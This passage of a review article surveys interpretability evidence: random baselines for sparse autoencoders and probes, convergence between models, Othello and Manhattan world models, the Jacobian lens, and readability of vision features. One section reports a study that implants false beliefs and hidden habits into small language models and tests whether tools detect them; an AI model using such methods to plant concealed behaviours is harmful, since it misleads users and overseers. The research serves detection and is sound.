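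A high average auto-interpretability score is therefore not evidence that training produced the features. Heap and colleagues do not claim that trained models learn no features, and their result doesn't show how many they learn. The result may also depend on the data. They cite a chess study by Karvonen and colleagues (2024), in which sparse autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained transformers than in random ones. Single words are sparse and meaningful before any network processes them, but a useful chess concept such as a fork need not appear as a sparse pattern in the record of a game.

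### Random parts inside the autoencoder

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) uses only trained language models and randomizes parts of the autoencoder instead. The researchers began with artificial data whose true features they knew. Each 100-dimensional vector was a sum of about 20 features from a set of 3,200, some far more common than others. All four autoencoder designs explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, mostly those of the most common features, while the fourth recovered 43%. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right directions.

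They then trained autoencoders on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, while keeping some parts random. In one version, the decoder's directions stayed at their random starting values. In another, training could change them, but the cosine similarity between each direction and its starting value had to stay at 0.8 or more. In a third, the encoder's weights stayed random, so chance largely determined which inputs activated each feature.

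The table gives results for one autoencoder design. The probing column gives the accuracy of a probe that uses the single most relevant feature to predict a property such as the topic of a news story, where guessing gives 0.5. For the editing column, the researchers copied selected features from a word such as "Tokyo" to a word such as "Paris". The score averages how often the intended attribute (here, the country) changed and how often other attributes, such as the language, stayed the same.

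| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder close to random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder frozen at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder frozen at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Auto-interpretability scores were also similar, at 0.90 for the fully trained autoencoder and 0.88 for the one whose decoder stayed close to its random start. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good scores on these measures don't establish that an autoencoder has found meaningful features. With tens of thousands of features available, some will match a given topic by chance.

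The random versions did worse than fully trained autoencoders in most comparisons. In tests with three runs per setting, full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. An edit that changes nothing would still get an editing score of 0.5, because it would fail the first half of the test and pass the second, and the score averages the two. The frozen decoder scored close to that, at 0.55, but in layer 19 of the same model even the fully trained autoencoder scored only 0.51.

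The autoencoder that did best could still have learned a good deal about the real features. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting value can reach a cosine of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that value, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, whereas two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The fully frozen decoder is a cleaner test, and its probing score of 0.69 is the best evidence that this measure hardly depends on learned directions.

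### Random labels and random features for probes

Linear probes need two null tests, because the probe and the network can each produce a high score even if the network's training contributed nothing. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks test the probe. They assign each word a random label and keep it for every occurrence, so "cat" might always be 7 and "ran" always 3. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising words.

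Subtracting the accuracy on the control task can change which layer looks more readable. In ELMo, a language model from 2018, probes on the first layer identified parts of speech slightly more accurately than probes on the second, but the second layer's probes scored substantially higher after the subtraction.

Control tasks don't show whether the network had to learn anything. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, argue that a wide enough layer with random weights makes almost any smooth function of the input linearly decodable. Suppose the input is a single number t, and three neurons compute ReLU(t), ReLU(t − 1) and ReLU(t − 2). A linear probe with weights 1, 2 and 2 gives 1, 4 and 9 when t is 1, 2 and 3. The probe matches t² at these three points, which no linear function of t could do, even though no one trained the neurons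 to compute squares. With more neurons, the probe can follow the curve more closely and over a wider range. An untrained layer may allow this with far fewer neurons than a probe would need to fit arbitrary labels, so a probe on that layer could pass a control task too.

Kutluozen and colleagues therefore reverse the probe. They predict the activity from the variables with a linear function and measure the share of its variance that the function explains, which they call reverse predictivity. In the first section's original arrangement of red and blue squares and circles, shape and colour account for all the variance among the four means, so reverse predictivity is 1. When the blue square moves to (0, 0, 2), ordinary linear probes for shape and colour still work perfectly, but the interaction between the two variables now accounts for 0.5 of a total variance of 2.5, so reverse predictivity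 falls to 0.8. The abstraction score falls from 1 to 0 in the same case, so the two measures are related but far from equivalent.

Kutluozen and colleagues first tested reverse predictivity in a simulation with two hidden variables, which a fixed random function turned into 256 inputs for a small ReLU network. Once the layers had about 100 neurons, a linear probe recovered the variables almost perfectly from an untrained network. With 1,024 neurons, reverse predictivity was about 0.2 without training, 0.78 after training without weight decay and 0.99 after training with strong weight decay. Both trained networks allowed perfect decoding. This supports the compression account, because weight decay made the variables dominate the activity, but it also suggests that weight decay wasn't needed to make them decodable.

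They then tested the image model DINOv3 on cartoon scenes of people and animals at 12 known coordinates. Decoding scores (r²) averaged 0.88 for the trained model and 0.33 for the same architecture with random weights. When they tuned the penalty on the probe's weights, the untrained score doubled to 0.66, so much of the original gap came from the probe's settings. Reverse predictivity, the share of variance in the model's activity that the coordinates explain, was 0.18 for the trained model and 0.02 for the untrained one. The 12 coordinates can't explain more variance than the 12 directions in which the activity varies most, and in one visual style this ceiling was 0.61. The trained model reached 35% of the ceiling and the untrained one 5%.

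Probes on the trained model also transferred better to a second visual style with the same layout of objects. The average correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 for the trained model and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the untrained one. A wide random layer therefore can't account for everything that probes find in DINOv3, but these 12 variables are also far from making up most of the model's activity.

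Low reverse predictivity can have several explanations, though. A variable can be important to the output while causing little of the variance, or it can be represented along a curve, as the days of the week are in language models. Positions could be decoded better from larger versions of DINOv3 but accounted for a smaller share of the variance, perhaps because those versions represented more of everything else. On dSprites and MPI3D, the trained model had lower reverse predictivity than the untrained one, even though the variables could be decoded better from it. The untrained model's activity varied in only a few directions, so the variables could more easily explain a large share of it.

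### Shuffled pairs and convergence between models

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis holds that capable models converge on similar representations, and shuffling provides a different null test for it. If a vision model and a language model represent matching images and captions in similar ways, the similarity should disappear when researchers pair each image with a random caption. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that some standard measures stay well above zero even then.

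One of these is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two networks' full sets of similarities between inputs and equals 1 if they match apart from an overall scale. For two networks with d neurons whose activity consists of unrelated random numbers, the expected CKA on n inputs is roughly d/(n + d). With 1,024 inputs, that is 0.11 for 128 neurons and 0.89 for 8,192. Wider models can therefore look more alike just because they are wider. Another measure counts how many of each input's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both networks. With 1,024 inputs, the overlap expected by chance is 10/1,023, or about 1%, at any width.

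Depth also biases the comparison, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models give 144 pairs of layers and two 32-layer models give 1,024, so the highest score tends to increase with depth even if the networks are unrelated.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both biases by shuffling the pairs many times and finding the highest score across all layers after each shuffle. They set a threshold τ that only about 5% of these scores exceed, and convert the real score s to

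(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

with negative results set to zero. A raw score of 0.5 becomes 0.44 if τ is 0.1, but only 0.17 if τ is 0.4.

They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 images with captions. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, which rotates one representation to fit the other as closely as possible, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For shared neighbours, it stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are close together, but not on the overall geometry. The corrected CKA correlation is still positive, so some evidence for global convergence remains, though it is much weaker than it first appeared.

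*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this comparison changed two things at once. The shared-neighbour measure is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The paper therefore adds a global measure that also ignores exact distances. It 
finds each model's minimum spanning tree, which is the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs, and counts the links that two models share. After the same correction, this overlap also tended to increase with model size, and all 204 pairs scored above chance.

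You et al. then gave a shared link less weight the more its length differed between the two models. At one setting, where a 10% difference in length cut a link's weight to about 39%, the average score fell to 39% of its original value for neighbours and 35% for the tree. Any such penalty must lower the score, so the more important result is that stricter settings also weakened the trend with model size for both measures. They conclude that models converge on which inputs are related, both locally and globally, but much less on the distances between them.

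The evidence for the global part is not fully independent of local agreement. A minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half the tree. Two models that agree only on close neighbours would therefore share many links, which may help explain why the two measures had a rank correlation of 0.97 across the pairs.

*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) notes that the idealised result that Huh and colleagues derived requires models to agree on distances, whereas the neighbour measure does not constrain them. Because models agree only weakly on distances, the surviving evidence falls short of that result. It is also little evidence of readability, since two models can agree on which images are neighbours without having a consistent direction for shape or colour.

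*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* gives another reason why wider models might look more alike. With more dimensions, feature directions can be closer to perpendicular and so interfere less. Across 30 models, the directions found by sparse autoencoders were closer to perpendicular in wider models, but the raw activity vectors were not. If this explanation is right, wider models look more alike partly because they really are more similar. But random directions also become closer to perpendicular as dimensions increase, so the finding needs a comparison with frozen random decoders like those of Korznikov and colleagues.

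Shuffling rules out similarity that would appear between unrelated data, but not similarity that untrained networks get from processing the same inputs. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average CKA of 0.864 between language models with random weights and 0.612 between trained ones. Random networks may resemble one another because they all preserve much of the similarities between input texts, while training changes those similarities in different ways. The result is evidence that a high CKA between two language models needn't come from training. The paper treats it as evidence against convergence on a common model of reality, but this is less clear. Images and captions don't share an input format, so the random-weight baseline doesn't transfer directly to comparisons between vision and language models.

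### Separating data, architecture and tool

If a random network scores well, the structure could come from three sources. The inputs may already contain it, and the random weights may preserve it. If an input is a sparse sum of features, x = Dz, then a random layer's output Wx = (WD)z is a sparse sum of the same features along new directions. The architecture may also create structure, for example because ReLU sets many values to zero. Or the tool may be flexible enough to find structure in anything. An untrained baseline can't separate these sources, because all three are still present.

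A control that could separate them would apply the same tool with and without the untrained network, to real inputs and to random noise with the same mean and covariance. Each source predicts a different pattern of scores:

| Input to the tool | Structure from the data | Structure from the architecture | Structure from the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real inputs, no network | High | Low | High |
| Noise passed through the untrained network | Low | High | High |
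| Noise, no network | Low | Low | High |

Heap and colleagues ran a version of this control on artificial data. Their sparse autoencoders needed far fewer active features to describe structured inputs than to describe noise, so the sparsity came at least partly from the data. The gap was much smaller after both kinds of input had passed through a random two-layer network, which made even the noise easier to describe sparsely, so the architecture contributed too. They leave open which source matters more in full-sized transformers. For auto-interpretability, their noise variant suggests that consistent word vectors are necessary, but that variant used trained weights, so it doesn't fill the second row of the table.

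Probes need a slightly different control, because noise contains no variable to decode. An experimenter can instead probe the raw input and the untrained network, then repeat both tests with random labels. Success on the raw input suggests that the data explains the result, while success on random labels suggests that the probe does. If the variable is decodable from the untrained network but not from its input, as t² was, the data and the architecture produced the result together. Repeating the test with other widths and activation functions would show which parts of the architecture matter.

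## Evidence from trained language and vision models

Comparing a trained network with an untrained one can show that training produced a structure, but not which part of the training produced it. In ordinary language models, it is also hard to know which internal variables to expect. Board games avoid this second problem because we can work out the position after each move from a record of the moves, even though the record doesn't include it.

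### A board that the training data never lists

In Othello, two players place discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move from the previous ones. An arbitrary token represented each of the 60 playable squares, so the model had to learn from the games alone which squares were neighbours. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. For a second model, they removed every training game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was still only 0.02%, so memorised games can't explain the result.

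Li and colleagues then fitted probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong on 1.7% in the network's best layer. They were wrong on about 25% when the network was untrained, so the probe's flexibility was not the main reason for its success. The researchers concluded that the model represented the board nonlinearly.

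*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) overturned that conclusion by relabelling the discs as "mine" and "yours", as the first section described. To see why this works, suppose the activity for an occupied square is mu + tv, where u and v are directions, m is 1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and t is 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The disc is black when m and t are equal, so its colour is the product mt. Changing a disc from white to black moves the activity by 2u on black's turn and by −2u on white's. The abstraction score for colour across the two players' turns is therefore −1, and no single linear probe can read colour on both. The score for ownership is 1, because changing a disc from the opponent's to the mover's shifts the activity by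 2u on either turn.

The linear colour probe, at about 75% accuracy, also does slightly worse than a probe that detects only whether a square is occupied and guesses the colour of each disc. On average, about 53% of squares are empty, so such a probe would be right about 53 + 47/2 = 76.5% of the time. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) uses a stricter baseline, based on where discs were placed but not on any flips. The reported figures imply that this baseline is right about 80% of the time, which is also better than the linear colour probe. The linear ownership probe closes 92% of the gap between this baseline and a perfect score.

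One of Nanda and colleagues' baselines, a linear probe on an untrained network, is less useful because the probe was probably badly fitted. It was right only 34–37% of the time, although always answering "empty" would be right about 53% of the time. In Li and colleagues' version of this test, linear colour probes on an untrained network were right 71–73% of the time, about what knowing which squares are occupied would give.

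### Editing the board

To test whether the model used its internal representation of the board, Li and colleagues changed the model's internal activity until their probe reported a different state for one square. They then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. If the altered board had N legal moves, they took the model's top N predictions and counted the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves missing from them. The average was 0.12 errors per case, against 2.68 without the intervention. For boards that no legal game could reach, the average was only 0.06, even though the model could not have learned its predictions for them from examples.

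Nanda and colleagues got similar results by adding a vector at each layer in the "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction for a square. Flipping a disc this way gave an average of 0.10 errors, and erasing one gave 0.02. Ownership can therefore be decoded linearly, and it causally affects the model's output. They also found some attention heads that attend only to the current player's moves and others that attend only to the opponent's, which suggests how the model might compute ownership.

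However, the model can also find legal moves without relying on its internal board. From about the middle of the game, the correct moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board. Late in the game, most empty squares are legal moves, so a simpler rule may often suffice. Editing the internal board still changed the predictions at this stage, and Nanda and colleagues suggest that several circuits work in parallel.

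The supervision account explains why the model represents ownership, since a move is legal only if it traps the opponent's discs. The compression account also explains it, because ownership lets one set of rules serve both players, while a model that tracked colours would need separate rules for black and white or an extra step to convert colour to ownership. Neither account by itself explains why the representation is linear halfway through the network. Nanda and colleagues suggest an architectural reason, that a matrix multiplication can easily extract a different set of linear features for each neuron, but leave a full explanation to future work.

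Other models trained on Othello learn similar features. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models, including GPT-2, T5 and LLaMA-2, and matched their features to the board with up to 99% accuracy without labelled examples. All seven are transformers, so the result does not show whether a model with a very different architecture would learn the same features. *MetaOthello* (2026) also cites comparable representations in models that play chess.

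### Accurate prediction without a coherent map

A model can make legal predictions and be probed successfully yet still make serious errors about the state of the world. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column can hold 1,000 discs, a model that picks columns at random, without using any information about the board, makes a legal choice in more than 99% of positions.

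Vafa and colleagues therefore test longer continuations. Their compression test takes two sequences of moves that lead to the same state and checks whether the model accepts the same continuations after both. Their distinction test takes two sequences that lead to different states. Some continuations are legal after only one of the two, and the test measures how many of these the model correctly accepts after that sequence and rejects after the other.

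Their main experiment used routes between the 4,580 intersections in a map of Manhattan. Transformers received a start and a destination and learned to predict each turn. Some were trained on shortest routes, some on shortest routes after random changes to street lengths, and some on random walks. In every case, nearly all the predicted turns were legal, and a linear probe identified the current intersection at least 91% of the time, compared with 10% for an untrained model. The table gives the results of the stricter tests, including tests of Li and colleagues' two Othello models. In the last column, each move had a 10% chance of being replaced by a random legal one.

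| Training data | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes or games with replaced moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan, shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Manhattan, altered street lengths | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Manhattan, random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Othello, random games | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The model trained on shortest routes failed nearly all these tests, although the current location was easy to decode from it. Even the model trained on random walks had no coherent map. When the researchers drew the streets implied by its routes, some pointed in impossible directions or passed over others. The drawing was far more accurate when they instead used routes from the true map with random errors added at the model's error rate.

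Random data seems to help because it covers states that purposeful data leaves out. A model trained only on sensible routes can often predict the next turn without tracking its exact position. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reconciles the Othello and Manhattan results by arguing that a model recovers the structure of its world only as far as the data require. This is close to the supervision account, but adds that the examples matter as well as the form of the task.

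The amount of data also differed. There were 20 million random Othello games but only about 140,000 championship games, and 91 million random walks but 2.9 million shortest routes. Quantity can't fully explain the Manhattan result, though. The set with altered street lengths had 31 million routes, and the model trained on it was as large as the one trained on random walks, yet it did no better than the model trained on shortest routes.

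The comparison between the two Othello models has another weakness. A model of championship play should give low probability to legal but bad moves, and the distinction test penalizes it for doing so. This objection applies less to the test with replaced moves, which requires only legal games, though the replacements also lead to positions that experts would rarely reach.

### What carries over to a new task

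*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested how models generalise when they learn something new. For a game such as Othello, the test assigns each board position a random label of 0 or 1, trains the model further on a few labelled games, and examines its predictions for other games. This is repeated many times with new labels. A model that generalises by board position should give matching predictions for games that reach the same board, and often different ones for games that reach different boards.

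The Othello models tended instead to generalise by the set of legal next moves. Two boards can have different discs but the same legal moves, and a model that generalises this way will treat them alike. This fits the supervision account well, because the set of legal moves is what the original training targets revealed. The result is also consistent with the successful edits to the board, because a model can use a variable to compute its predictions without relying on that variable when it learns an unrelated task.

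In the same study, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated orbits. It accurately predicted planets' paths, even in solar systems outside its training data. But when they trained it further to predict the force on each planet, its predictions were poor, and the formula that best described them bore no resemblance to Newton's law of gravity. The formula also changed with the sample of solar systems. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that this failure persisted with 20 billion tokens of training data and that its cause remained unclear.

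One possible cause is that the original task hardly required the model to represent force. The simulation left out the pull between planets, and a planet much lighter than its sun follows almost the same path whatever its mass. But the force on the planet is proportional to its mass. A model could therefore predict the orbit very well without representing the planet's mass, which is needed to calculate the force.

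### Co-occurrence in the training text

The statistics of the training data might also explain why models represent some variables linearly but not others. Merullo and colleagues compared relations such as country–capital and company–chief executive in two language models, GPT-J and OLMo 7B, and found a link between linear maps and frequent co-occurrence. In Lee and colleagues' classification of the literature, this is the only study of when linear representations appear.

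Each model had one architecture, one optimiser and one training objective, so none of these can explain by itself why two relations in the same model differ. The finding is therefore good evidence that the data supply much of the structure. But the relations also differ in other ways. Companies far outnumber countries, and they change chief executives much more often than countries change capitals. Frequent pairs also produce more training updates, so the cause could be how much the model was trained on each relation.

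Older word vectors show that co-occurrence can produce some linear structure without a deep network. GloVe, a 2014 method, fits one vector to each word using counts of which words appear near each other. Lee and colleagues report that simple arithmetic on these vectors solved 75% of one set of analogies of the form "a is to b as c is to what?". On a larger, more varied set, accuracy fell below 30%, so the regularities covered only some relations.

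Co-occurrence statistics partly overlap with supervision, because a model trained to predict the next word learns from those statistics. To support the data explanation over the supervision one, researchers would have to show that frequency changes the format in which a model represents a relation, even when the model predicts that relation equally well.

### Words bound to positions

Just as a sum of single attributes can't show which shape has which colour, a sum of word vectors can't distinguish "cats chase dogs" from "dogs chase cats". McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether networks solve this by combining each word with its position. In their formula, the representation is

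W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

where fᵢ is a vector for an item, rᵢ is a vector for its role (such as subject or object), and ⊗ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the other. For example, let the letters A and C be the numbers 1 and 3, and let the roles "first" and "second" be (1, 0) and (0, 1). Leaving out W and b, CA becomes 3(1, 0) + 1(0, 1) = (3, 1), while AC becomes (1, 3).

The researchers fitted this formula to a network's activity, then replaced the activity with the formula's output and checked whether the rest of the network still gave the right answer. The behaviour changed little, both in small networks that manipulated lists and in seven large language models. Edits based on the formula also had the intended effect. When the researchers edited the representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" by moving "clever" to the role of the object's adjective, the model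 behaved as if the lawyer were clever.

This structure is partly abstract. In the formula, changing the subject from "cats" to "dogs" moves the activity by W((f_dogs − f_cats) ⊗ r_subject), whatever the verb and object are. Changing the object from "cats" to "dogs" generally moves it in a different direction. A probe for the subject should therefore work across sentences with different objects, but a probe for "cats" fitted on subjects may fail when "cats" is the object.

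The small networks included transformers, recurrent networks and multi-layer perceptrons, which are plain stacks of fully connected layers. This structure therefore does not require any feature found only in transformers. But McCoy and colleagues allow W to stretch and rotate the representation, so they do not test whether single neurons have the same meanings in different architectures. The formula also generalised to combinations left out of the fitting, such as "scientist" as the subject of a sentence, which is evidence that it does not merely store a vector for every pair of word and role.

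### Words that a model has not written

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a way to read the middle layers of a language model as lists of words. An older tool, the logit lens, applies the model's final output matrix directly to an earlier layer's activity, which works only if the layers use the same coordinates. The Jacobian lens first estimates how activity in the earlier layer affects the final one:

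1. For a thousand prompts, calculate how a small change in a layer's activity at one position would change the final layer's activity there and at every later position. The matrix of these effects is called a Jacobian.
2. Average the matrices over positions and prompts to get one matrix J for the layer.
3. To read an activity vector h, multiply it by J, rescale the result, and apply the model's output matrix. This gives every word or word piece in the vocabulary a score.

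Averaging over prompts matters because a direction can affect a word's score for reasons specific to one prompt. Suppose a change along one direction raises the score of "spider" by 2 in one prompt and has no effect in nine others, while a change along another direction raises it by 1 in all ten. The average effects are 0.2 and 1, so the lens associates "spider" mainly with the second direction.

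When the researchers asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the lens showed "halfway" and "done" as the count progressed, although neither word was in the prompt or the answer. In other examples, the lens showed words that named a bug in code or the function of a protein.

The method guarantees part of this readability. Every readout is a list of words because the last step uses the model's vocabulary, so a concept without its own single token can't appear directly. The lens also selects directions for their average effect on later words. We could calculate such directions for an untrained network too, so their existence is not evidence of learned structure.

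The method does not guarantee that a model uses these directions to reason silently, so Gurnee and colleagues tested this by suppressing the part of the activity made up of a few strong lens directions. The model still wrote fluently, understood its input and made many automatic inferences, but struggled with more complex internal reasoning. Its fluent writing suggests that suppression did not simply damage its ability to produce words. Most of the model's features lay outside the suppressed part, so the evidence concerns only a small share of what the model represents. The readouts were also mostly meaningless in roughly the first third of the layers.

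The structure exists before post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, so next-word prediction appears to be enough to produce it. Post-training changes its contents: afterwards, words for an assistant's reactions, such as empathy or concern about safety, appeared while the model was still reading the user's message. When the structure arises during pretraining is unknown, and comparing the finished base model with the assistant can't reveal it.

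In a further experiment, Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour then improved in conversations without interruptions, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the lens. Removing the representations of these words largely reversed the improvement. This supports the supervision account, because training the model on what to say changed the representations it used even when it wasn't stating ethical principles.

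Compression and architecture can also explain why a model would reason in this format. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a common format lets one part of a network write a result once for many other parts to read. Compression favours this kind of reuse, and transformers make it easy because every layer reads from and adds to the same residual stream.

### Category labels and readable image features

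*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx et al., 2026) compared vision models trained with different kinds of targets. Two vision transformers, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, learned from category labels. The other four were foundation models, meant for general use. CLIP and SigLIP learned to match images with captions, and DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone.

The researchers extracted features with sparse autoencoders and showed participants images that strongly activated each one. Participants then clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new image, or described it in their own words. The click score is 50 for a spot with average activity and 100 for the most active spot. Agreement measures how similar people's descriptions were. The analysis covered about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

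| Model | Training targets | Click score | Agreement | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Category labels | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Category labels | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Captions | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Captions | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

ViT-B scored higher than every foundation model of similar size on both measures. Participants were most confident about DINOv2, which had the lowest scores, so people can find a feature readable while misunderstanding it. Performance on other vision tasks did not predict readability, which counts against the idea that better models naturally become easier to read.

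The supervision account can explain ViT-B's lead by the fact that category labels are human concepts, but captions also contain human concepts, and CLIP and SigLIP, which were trained on captions, scored lower. Colin and colleagues found that readability correlated with how localized a model's features were within an image and with how closely the model agreed with people about broad categories. DINOv3, whose training explicitly encourages local features, scored higher than DINOv2. With only six models, these correlations can't identify a cause.

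The choice of features may also have favoured the supervised models. Colin and colleagues trained the sparse autoencoders on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and selected the features that mattered most for predicting its labels. A foundation model may have readable features for textures, depth or writing that matter little for predicting these labels. The study also examined only one layer near the end of each model, where training on labels has the most direct effect.

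Earlier studies used an easier test, in which participants chose which of two images would activate a feature. Colin and colleagues repeated this test with example images that gave almost no information about the feature. Participants were still right 60% of the time for one model and 54% for another, although guessing should give 50%. Measuring each model's score from these baselines reversed the models' ranking.

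### The same behaviour from different training

Vision models trained on different targets also behave differently, which might explain why some are more readable than others. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reduced this problem by implanting each of three habits in language models in several ways: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, and mentioning submarines in military contexts. The researchers built 61 models from two small open models, OLMo2-1B and Gemma-3-1b, and adjusted the training so that versions with the same habit showed it about equally often.

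Some versions learned from example conversations or from documents written as if the habit were an established fact. Others used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one response in a pair over the other. Most versions acquired the habit after the model's ordinary training. For the "integrated" version, the researchers changed part of OLMo's original preference-training data and reran that stage, so the model learned the habit along with everything else.

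They then tried to detect each habit from the model's activity, using the Jacobian lens and three other tools, including the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activity. Results varied greatly between versions with the same habit, and the integrated versions were often among the hardest to read. The other differences between training methods were not consistent across habits, tools and base models. How often a model shows a behaviour therefore does not determine how readable its internal activity is.

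The researchers trained another 96 models on conversations generated by models that already had a habit. These were generally much harder to read than the versions taught from example conversations, although both groups had the same type of training. The objective alone can't explain this difference, so the source of the examples must matter too.

"Readable" has a narrow meaning here, because the oracle read activity from prompts unrelated to the habit, and the steering test used unrelated prompts too. A model trained only on submarines may carry some trace of them on every prompt, while one that learned the habit alongside other material may represent submarines only when they are relevant. The second model would be harder to read by this measure, even if a linear probe could easily decode the habit in a military conversation.

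### Causes that change together

The comparisons in trained models differ in which possible causes they hold constant.

| Comparison | Objective | Training data | Size | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, random and championship games | Same | Different | Same | Same |
| Manhattan, shortest routes and random walks | Same | Different | Different | Same type |
| Frequent and rare relations in one language model | Same | Different | Same | Same |
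| ViT-B and the foundation models | Different | Different | Similar | Similar |
| Versions of one implanted habit in OLMo | Often different | Different | Same | Same |

The training data differs in every row, and no row changes only the objective. Comparing the rows therefore can't separate the effects of what a model must predict and which examples it sees. Compression is no easier to isolate, because the same number of weights can be too few for one dataset and more than enough for another. For example, a championship game and a random game contain about the same number of moves, but a network may need far more of its capacity to predict expert play, which leaves less for the rules of the board.

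## Experiments that would separate the explanations

In trained language and vision models, the data, the targets and the pressure to compress usually change together. In a small network, an experimenter can change one while holding the others fixed, and write down what each explanation predicts before training starts. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI researchers rarely make such predictions, except about training loss, and mostly describe finished models.

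### What each explanation predicts

The table lists seven changes to a network that learns to report an object's shape and colour. Each entry gives what one explanation, taken alone, would predict for the change's effect on the abstraction score for shape.

| Change | Compression | Supervision | Architecture | Same prediction from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widen the network | Falls, if scarce neurons are the cause | No change | No change | Supervision and architecture |
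| Remove weight decay | Falls, if the penalty is the cause | No change | No change | Supervision and architecture |
| Add targets that need no new variable | Rises | No change | No change | Supervision and architecture |
| Replace both labels with their exclusive-or | Falls | Falls | No change | Compression and supervision |
| Rotate the activation function's axes | No change | No change | No change, but single-variable neurons give way to single-variable directions along the new axes | All three for abstraction; compression and supervision for axis alignment |
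| Shuffle the labels between images | Falls | Falls | No change | Compression and supervision |
| Do not train | Low | Low | High or low, since some effects of architecture need training | Possibly all three |

No single experiment in the table distinguishes supervision from both compression and architecture. Changing what the labels require also changes the most compact code, so supervision and compression both predict the same drop in readability for exclusive-or labels and for shuffled ones. Evidence for supervision must therefore combine several results, showing that the labels affect readability but width, weight decay and redundant targets do not.

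The first three rows isolate compression, but each tests only one version of it. If gradient descent favours simple solutions without any penalty, removing weight decay may change nothing even though compression is the cause. The row on rotated axes also has an exception. In the energy-cost theorem of Whittington and colleagues, neurons separate the variables only because their activity can't be negative. If we rotate the directions in which activity must be non-negative, that version of compression predicts the same movement as the architecture account.

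The redundant targets could be weighted sums, such as 0.8 × shape + 0.6 × colour, with each variable coded as +1 or −1. A network that already represents shape and colour can produce these sums without representing anything else. According to the counting argument, every extra output increases the saving from shared directions. But in the linear model of Yang and colleagues, these targets leave the final score unchanged because they contain no interaction between shape and colour.

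### A factorial experiment on shape and colour

A factorial experiment trains networks on every combination of the chosen settings, so it can detect a cause that works only when another is present. In the design proposed here, each input is one of four vectors, for red squares, red circles, blue squares and blue circles, plus random noise. The four vectors are orthogonal and equally long, which gives the inputs an abstraction score of 0, so the network can't just preserve structure already in them. The network has one hidden layer and minimises the squared error.

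| Factor | Levels | Explanation it mainly tests |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | Shape and colour; shape, colour and ten weighted sums; exclusive-or alone | Supervision and compression |
| Weight decay | None; moderate | Compression |
| Width | 64 neurons; 1,024 neurons | Compression |
| Activation function | Tanh; ReLU | Architecture |
| Activation axes | The neurons' own; rotated | Architecture |

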